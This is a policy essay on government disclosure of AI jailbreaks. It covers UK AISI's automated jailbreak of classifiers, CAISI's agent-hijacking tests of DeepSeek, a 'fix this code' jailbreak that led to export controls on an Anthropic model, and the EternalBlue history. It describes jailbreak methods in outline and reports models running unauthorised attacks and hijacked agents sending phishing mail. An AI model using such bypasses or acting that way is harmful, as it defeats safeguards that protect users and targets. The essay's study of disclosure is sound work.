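OpenAI published its account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws about two months after the tests. CAISI's statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), followed thirteen days later and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same. The public therefore learned about these flaws from the companies whose products had them. The agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the companies had a right to control publication or the institutes let them publish first.

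UK AISI does publish results that embarrass a developer. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cyber evaluations, more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It ran these tests with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, and it also released a testing report. But unlike the full text of a working jailbreak, a finding about how a model tends to behave doesn't give an attacker a tool.

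UK AISI faced that danger when it announced its automated jailbreaking technique on 17 February 2026, because the technique worked against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The institute told the two companies beforehand, but UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* does not give the date. Both companies developed measures against the attack and continued to test their defences with the institute. They also checked the institute's claim that the attack was the first of its kind, and each confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind that had worked on its classifier.

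UK AISI withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the algorithm to limit the spread of the technique. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it. UK AISI called its approach "responsible disclosure", and the order of events matches that of coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. The institute published partly to inform others who defend AI systems, though it named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having received advance notice.

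Over two years, UK AISI found jailbreaks for every model it tested, although jailbreaking some of them came to require more time and skill. It worked with the companies on their defences but has not published most of its attacks in detail, so outsiders know about most of these flaws only in general terms.

### What the government may do with a finding

UK AISI says it works with developers to help them secure their systems and to help governments better understand AI's risks. NIST similarly says the 2026 American agreements are meant to support information-sharing and product improvements, and to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition.

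Evaluators from other parts of the American government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who deal with AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

In its announcements, NIST does not mention any limit on how the government may use a flaw, any duty to tell the developer, any deadline for doing so, or any rule against an evaluator from another department sharing an attack with colleagues there. The agreements may contain such terms, since a company that hands over an unprotected model has good reason to ask for confidentiality. But a clause that keeps the company's secrets from the public and competitors would not necessarily stop an agency from using a flaw against the company's foreign customers.

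CAISI's findings may also start to reach the White House more directly. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) cited a report by The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI leadership.

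### Testing without the developer's help

CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. To test how easily AI agents could be hijacked, CAISI gave them tasks in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on the user's login details.

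CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique on the models. With it, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

NIST did not say whether CAISI had told DeepSeek before publication. Advance notice mattered less here than it did for ChatGPT Agent because the jailbreak was already in common use, and a failure rate does very little to help attackers exploit the model or DeepSeek repair it. DeepSeek also could not have fixed the copies that people had already downloaded.

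The evaluation was mainly a warning to users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took it as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's task list also treats adversaries' models separately. It calls for assessing the vulnerabilities that arise from using them, including possible backdoors, but not for helping their developers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, argues that such test results should be used as evidence for restricting Chinese models. An agency collecting evidence for restrictions has little reason to help the developer remove the weaknesses it finds.

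The former official, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results went unpublished for months because the leaders of the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them. For users, the delay had the same effect as a decision to withhold the findings, but no one gave the kind of reasons that the VEP requires from an agency that wants to keep a software flaw secret.

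The institutes moved faster with Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its parameters downloadable by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, but they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. According to Just Security, UK AISI had never before published a standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

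One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, to measure how far a model could get towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never got as far as running an attacker's own code, which the strongest models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In another test, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes had switched off system-level safeguards on the American companies' hosted models to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

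Of the results, this safeguard failure comes closest to an AI flaw. A private warning would not have kept it secret for long, since anyone could have found it by asking the model for help with an attack. But a warning could still have helped Moonshot, which had a few days left to strengthen the model or delay the release before copies left its control. The assessment does not mention any contact with the company. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the parameters.

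Much of CAISI's other work on Chinese models raises no question of disclosure. NIST notices list assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 compares the model's abilities in fields such as mathematics and software engineering.

CAISI can publish failure rates showing that agents built on a Chinese model are easy to hijack, while keeping secret a method that works reliably on a particular agent. Such a method would be useful to an American intelligence agency because, according to Just Security, the Chinese military is adopting these models. But the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have also integrated models from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, so a method that worked against the Chinese military might also work against American programmers.

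## What the United States did in 2026: classified tests and the order against Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of how well AI models can break into computers. On 12 June his administration forced Anthropic to take its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline because of a jailbreak. The executive order had no rule on what the government should do when it learns of an AI flaw, and officials decided how to respond to the jailbreak in about a day of meetings and phone calls.

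### The June order

Part of the order concerns ordinary software flaws. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other, check that the flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist who now runs the security company Luta Security, said it covers open-source software and critical infrastructure.

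Gold Eagle is also meant to find flaws itself, and those flaws could fall under the VEP, although the order doesn't mention that process. If federal staff at the clearinghouse find a new flaw in hospital software, they could use the VEP's exemption for security research and tell the maker at once, or submit the flaw to the board and wait. The order doesn't say which they should do, or whether the NSA may use an unpatched flaw that a company has reported to the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that holding so much sensitive information in federal systems could also attract attackers. It noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

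The order called for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capability within 60 days. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Several departments help develop the benchmark, but the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

The government is to share its assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, or on what grounds. Even if the government shares its assessments freely, developers might not learn about a jailbreak, because the assessments measure what a model can do, such as how many known flaws it can turn into working exploits. To measure that, testers need either a version without safeguards or a way around the safeguards. If they have to find their own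 way around, they will have discovered a jailbreak, and the order doesn't cover what they should do with it.

The order also called for a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received the model, and help choose those partners. Access would be subject to "appropriate" protections, including requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and use. A requirement on use could stop an agency from exploiting a flaw it found during testing, but the order left the details to the agencies designing the arrangement. The order also stated that nothing in its section on the arrangement authorised a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme might have gaps, since major developers might decline to take part and 30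 days might be too short to find the risks.

A related presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, followed on 5 June. It directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so the agencies that look for weaknesses in these models are also customers for them. It also directed the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, to work with companies on protecting AI technology, which could include joint testing.

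### The jailbreak

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to vetted Glasswing partners and made Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, available to the public.

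The American government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had also told the government about the release date several times, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

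Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak. Anthropic asked Moussouris to read the researchers' paper, and she described their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, to review open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

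The request worked because a model has to find a flaw to fix it, just as it would to exploit it. A script that checks a patch may also have to attempt the attack the patch should stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

### Who told whom

Anthropic learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, before any official called. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed how it then reached the White House. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) and WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) add the officials' side. Together with Axios and Anthropic's statement, they give this sequence (times are Eastern):

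| When | From | To | Message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic | The jailbreak | Herrera and Nolan |
| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive | White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The same jailbreak, and a concern about the hacking ability of all leading models | Herrera and Nolan |
| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies | Senior officials | Further calls about the model | Axios |
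| By Friday 12 June | NSA | White House | Confirmation that users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails | WIRED |
| Friday, 1 pm | The government | Anthropic | A demand to take down both models within 90 minutes, without details of the threat | An Anthropic source in Axios |
| Friday, during three calls | Senior officials | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A request to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaw | Officials in POLITICO |
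| Friday, 5.21 pm | Commerce Department | Anthropic | A letter imposing export controls, without specifics about the concern | Anthropic |

The accounts differ on how deliberate Amazon's report was. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call with the White House about something else and was encouraged to take it to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that administration officials were already collecting information about the model from its customers, and that Amazon was answering their request for feedback. Amazon declined to discuss the conversations and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

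Whichever version is right, the government learned of the flaw from a third party within about two days of the model's release. Its own testers had already worked on the safeguards and apparently had not raised this technique as a reason to delay the release.

### Two accounts of the calls

Officials said Anthropic had refused a chance to avoid the export controls. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wrote the next day that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relayed this account. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Officials also said Bessent had told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

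People close to Anthropic denied that anyone had begged and said the first contact was an ultimatum with a 90-minute deadline. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in a public statement that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The first call had included "no details," so officials probably described the technique sometime that afternoon.

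These versions differ mainly over whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw. In both, he argued that the jailbreak was minor and did not agree to take the model down. POLITICO's official sources also recalled that he asked for more time and information. Anthropic could hardly have fixed the flaw within 90 minutes, since it had to train a new classifier, and the work and the negotiations over it took more than two weeks. Withdrawing the model was the only demand the company could have met by the deadline.

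Anthropic had the technical details, but they had come from Amazon. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's decision, and gave that report to Moussouris. The government's own contribution was the NSA's judgement that the jailbreak was serious, which Anthropic did not get in writing on the day.

Officials used this flaw as grounds for restricting the product, rather than disclosing or retaining it. Amazon had already told the developer, so there was no secret to keep. The jailbreak would also have been of little use to American spies. It supposedly gave ordinary users some of the hacking ability of Mythos, and the NSA was already using the latest version of Mythos. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the government would do with a flaw it wanted to use, such as a reliable way to hijack a foreign ministry's AI agents.

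### How serious was it?

The NSA's analysis is not public, so the published evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and its supporters. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that Anthropic's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

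Officials thought the jailbreak went much further. After several days of talks, the administration still believed that users could disable some of the guardrails and reach Mythos's more powerful abilities, people briefed on the matter told WIRED. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully answer this. The flaws in Amazon's report were either publicly known or planted, and seem to have been simple. Even though a weaker model succeeded with them, the same request might still let Fable 5 find difficult flaws that weaker models miss. The blogger thezvi proposed a better experiment in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Someone would use Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique to try to exploit real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw and the weaker models had not. The tester would not know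 in advance where the flaw was. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

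Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the Fable jailbreak. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. But if some officials already wanted such a step and the jailbreak partly served as an occasion for it, the government might notify another company with a similar flaw privately and give it a few weeks to repair it.

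### An export rule as an off switch

The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any user abroad or to any foreign national. Under what export lawyers call the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 pm on 12 June.

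When Amodei realised what the letter meant, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told him that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The order also affected people who were looking for flaws. Glasswing partners lost access to the model they were using to check their own software, and the NSA lost access too, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported. Thezvi pointed out that the order shut out UK AISI, one of the main outside testers of Anthropic's safeguards.

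According to Herrera and Nolan, the United States had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told them the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Bullock also saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied but objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

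### Repairs, retests and return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. They met CAISI's researchers and staff of the national cyber director at the Commerce Department, but the talks ended on Monday with the controls still in place. The same day, security researchers sent the administration an open letter. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

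Part of the difficulty was that officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no model has such guardrails. Anthropic argued that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA tested its changes and found them insufficient, according to the US official in Axios, and Anthropic made more changes. Government testers and developers usually have this kind of exchange, but here the heads of several agencies had to approve the result before Anthropic could offer its product again.

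The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that didn't mention Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available the next day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations.

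Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, notifies the user, and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something like this in June, when she argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defensive work.

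CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is known only second-hand, from two reports that seem to conflict. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official cited by Axios said that CAISI had found the first round of changes not good enough. Both may be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one particular request. But if CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker. CAISI does not appear to have published anything that would settle the question.

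To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company said it would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand. It also said it would notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak, share the safeguards it builds in response, take part in the clearinghouse, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government research. It has begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

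Nearly all of this information goes from the company to the government. Anthropic's list contains no matching promise that the government will tell the company about jailbreaks its agencies find. After the episode, an American agency was more likely to learn of a serious flaw in Claude soon after its discovery, but Anthropic had no new public assurance that the NSA would tell it about flaws the NSA discovers on its own.

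On 26 June OpenAI said that, after conversations with officials, it would at first limit three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, and that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Another person in the same report called this a "de-facto licensing regime", though less than two weeks earlier the executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

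Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described a broader worry that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. An engineer at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it to the government could take a product away from millions of users. That might encourage some researchers to report and deter others.

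### CAISI goes quiet

During these talks, the government was also publishing less about its tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. On 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd sent a letter asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He stressed the centre's role in finding vulnerabilities in Chinese models. His letter makes the Journal's report more credible because he belongs to the president's party.

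CAISI published assessments of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after the order, so the pause either ended for some models or never covered them all. CAISI's list of publications at NIST shows no comparable report on a new American model since the order. American developers can still learn their results privately, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to repeat, as with CAISI's opinion of Fable 5.

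Even some findings on Chinese models seem to have stayed unpublished. In a letter of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) criticised the centre for refusing to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Khanna also asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had removed two of the centre's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and that the centre had deleted documents about its testing agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* had reported the deletion, which the department did not explain.

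### The August framework

A White House official said the voluntary arrangement that the June order called for was ready by its deadline at the start of August. It provides for testing the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

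On 4 August officials went through the framework with major developers. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to this, according to Fortune (2026), but the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 12 August, when Campus Technology reported that talks with industry about the next steps were under way (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). No public version appears to have followed.

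The framework may well contain the rule that the executive order lacks. It could require the NSA to report every jailbreak it finds or let the agency withhold some, and a company deciding whether to hand over a model would presumably want to know which. The VEP also began as a classified policy. The new framework is less secret in that the companies whose products the government tests can read it, though their customers and the allied governments that use the same models cannot.

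### Control moves towards the White House

The struggle over who runs the testing became more visible in October. Three of the centre's senior staff were due to report to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. According to the account that Reuters relayed, Lutnick had invited both men as early as April to manage the testing with him. That would explain why Budd addressed the June letter to them and not to Lutnick, whose department houses the centre.

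By then the president had created another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the group would include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, the official Amazon had gone to with the Fable jailbreak. Clayton's office, ODNI, also has a seat on the VEP's board.

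## The case for disclosing every flaw

The simplest rule for a government that finds a flaw would be to tell the maker every time. Microsoft came close to asking for this in February 2017, when it called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. Brad Smith, the company's president, repeated the demand in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, two days after the WannaCry attack began.

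Other prominent supporters would allow some exceptions. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, President Obama appointed five advisers to the President's Review Group. In their December 2013 report, they concluded that fixing a flaw in widely used code serves the national interest better than using it to spy "in almost all instances". They would let an agency briefly use a zero-day for an urgent and significant national security priority if senior officials from all the departments concerned approved.

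In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier also stopped short of an absolute rule. He wanted the government to fix almost all the flaws it finds, "But not all, yet." Three years later, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, he proposed limiting secrecy to six months, with a right to appeal for six more in exceptional circumstances. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had sued to see the VEP policy, said in *The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is Unaccountable, Secretive, and Nonbinding* that it did not oppose all retention, or even the purchase of zero-days. It mainly wanted binding rules and published figures.

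Most of these supporters therefore disagree with current practice about how long a flaw may be kept secret and what can justify the secrecy. The VEP's board reviews each retained flaw every year but can renew the secrecy indefinitely. The VEP also allows secrecy on wider grounds than the Review Group recommended. Two of the group's members, Richard Clarke and Peter Swire, wrote in 2014 that Obama had accepted their recommendation. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubted this in *Did President Obama Accept Recommendation 30?*, published in Lawfare. As the New York Times had reported it, Obama's policy covered only "major flaws in Internet security" and allowed an exception for law enforcement, which the group had not proposed. The 2017 charter kept that exception.

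### From shared software to expected harm

The argument for disclosing every flaw is that friends and enemies use the same products, so a flaw kept secret exposes both. Schneier added that the United States has more to lose from the same unpatched flaw, because it has more critical systems, intellectual property and personal wealth online than China or Russia, and far more than North Korea.

The main risk when an agency keeps a flaw secret is that others will learn of it. Someone else may find the flaw independently, a target may notice an attack and copy it, or a thief may steal the exploit from the agency. In each case, someone outside the agency can then exploit the flaw while the public remains unprotected.

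These steps alone do not show that disclosure is better. Keeping a flaw secret for another year makes sense if the intelligence it provides is worth more than *p* × *H*, where *p* is the extra chance of an attack that year because of the secrecy, and *H* is the damage the attack would do. If *H* is $10 billion and *p* is only one percent, the expected damage from secrecy is $100 million that year. Supporters of disclosure rarely put a value on the intelligence, and outsiders have no good way to do so. Their case is therefore most convincing when *H* is very large, as it is for products that nearly everyone uses.

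Advocates of full disclosure also object that when an agency keeps a flaw secret, it gets the intelligence, but most of the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision. The EFF compared the NSA to a gambler staking the security of hundreds of millions of computer users.

Schneier considered the objection that if software contains a great many flaws, America and China will mostly find different ones, and patching one will hardly slow an attacker who can find another. He thought flaws probably were plentiful. But some are much easier to find than others, and different people tend to find those at around the same time. In his 2017 article, he argued that the abundance of flaws was a reason to keep each one secret only briefly, since an agency with a steady supply of new flaws can do without the old ones.

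### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published 300 megabytes of NSA attack code that worked against network security products from Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper and others. One tool made certain Cisco firewalls reveal passwords that an attacker could use to decrypt a company's private traffic. In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) thought the code had been stolen in 2013, probably from a server that the NSA used to disguise its operations. Attackers were using the flaws within 24 hours of the code's release.

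The NSA had apparently known for years that the tools were exposed. According to a Reuters report that EFF (2016) discussed, an employee or contractor had left them on a remote computer by mistake, and the agency found out soon afterwards. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools but did not warn Cisco or Fortinet, and it seems to have been reassured when the sensors detected nothing. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver pointed out that some of these attacks take place inside the victim's network, where outside sensors would probably miss them. The Defense Department had approved some of the affected products for its own networks.

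This case troubled people who accept some secrecy. Lawfare's *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day* argued that it is defensible for the NSA to keep a flaw secret when it is confident nobody else knows about it, but that the agency must tell the maker once it suspects an adversary has it.

The NSA did warn Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, but only after reportedly using the exploit for more than five years. The flaw was in an old version of Windows' file-sharing system, and EternalBlue let an attacker run commands remotely on a vulnerable machine. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, former officials told the Washington Post that the intelligence it produced was "unreal", but also that the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable if a target turned the exploit against the United States. The NSA alerted Microsoft when it realised that the Shadow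 Brokers had the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, followed on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself, at up to 10,000 computers an hour according to Columbia SIPA (2022). In England, it locked staff at 34 hospital trusts out of their devices, disrupted at least 46 other trusts and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The attack might have been much worse if a researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the program that evening.

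The American government blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack and said the attack had cost billions, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Early on, the risk modelling firm Cyence put the potential losses at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017).

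On 27 June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists*. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that the disruption spread from the companies it hit to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more. The flaw could therefore harm a firm that had no vulnerable computers, and the VEP's commercial question does not cover this kind of harm.

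### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

Microsoft's patch came out 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so defenders of the NSA can reasonably blame slow updating. The National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch, and that all the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The office also found that better firewall settings would have protected the organisations. Smith himself wrote that customers cannot defend themselves unless they update.

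Supporters of disclosure answer that years of secrecy left more machines unpatched when the attacks came. A hospital that takes a year to install updates would not yet have installed a patch released two months before the May 2017 attack, but it would have been safe if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2013. An earlier fix would also have come preinstalled on many newer computers and reached Windows XP, which Microsoft supported until April 2014.

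It is hard to say how much damage early disclosure would have prevented. Columbia SIPA notes that millions of systems still lacked updates after WannaCry, despite the publicity, so some owners would probably not have patched however long they had. NotPetya could also reach patched machines by using Mimikatz, a tool that collects passwords from a computer's memory. WannaCry is therefore better evidence for early disclosure than NotPetya, even though NotPetya probably did more damage.

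Schneier credited the NSA's warning to Microsoft with preventing "a true disaster". But a late warning works only if the agency notices the theft and decides to warn someone, and in the Cisco case it noticed but said nothing. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued against disclosing all flaws. Schneier (2017) replied in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that the secrecy of zero-days had become too fragile to rely on.

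### The same argument for AI models

These writers were discussing conventional software, but their first premise applies at least as well to the leading AI models. The public, companies and government departments, including the national security agencies, all use models from the same few developers. If planted instructions can make a foreign ministry's AI agent send out the ministry's files, they may well work on an American department's agent built on the same model.

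Stolen jailbreaks could also do harm sooner than stolen software exploits. Criminals or hostile states had to build EternalBlue into a larger program before they could attack with it, and WannaCry appeared about a month after the leak. A jailbreak is often just text, so anyone who stole a file of working jailbreaks could paste one into a chatbot immediately. The attack texts that UK AISI withheld when it announced its automated technique could have saved an attacker weeks of work.

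A developer that learns of the theft can often block the stolen attacks quickly, so the worst case is a theft that nobody notices. Even then, most of the stolen attacks would be outdated if the institute had already reported its jailbreaks and the developer had trained its classifiers on them.

AI institutes also risk losing access to models if they withhold flaws. The NSA did not face this risk with Windows, because it could buy a copy and look for flaws without Microsoft's help. UK AISI and CAISI depend on special access that developers give voluntarily, partly because the developers expect to get the results. If a developer discovered that an institute had withheld even one jailbreak for an intelligence agency, it could end that access, and other developers might do the same, so the government could lose early access to many future models. The developer might well find out, since tests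 of a hosted model can leave records on its servers.

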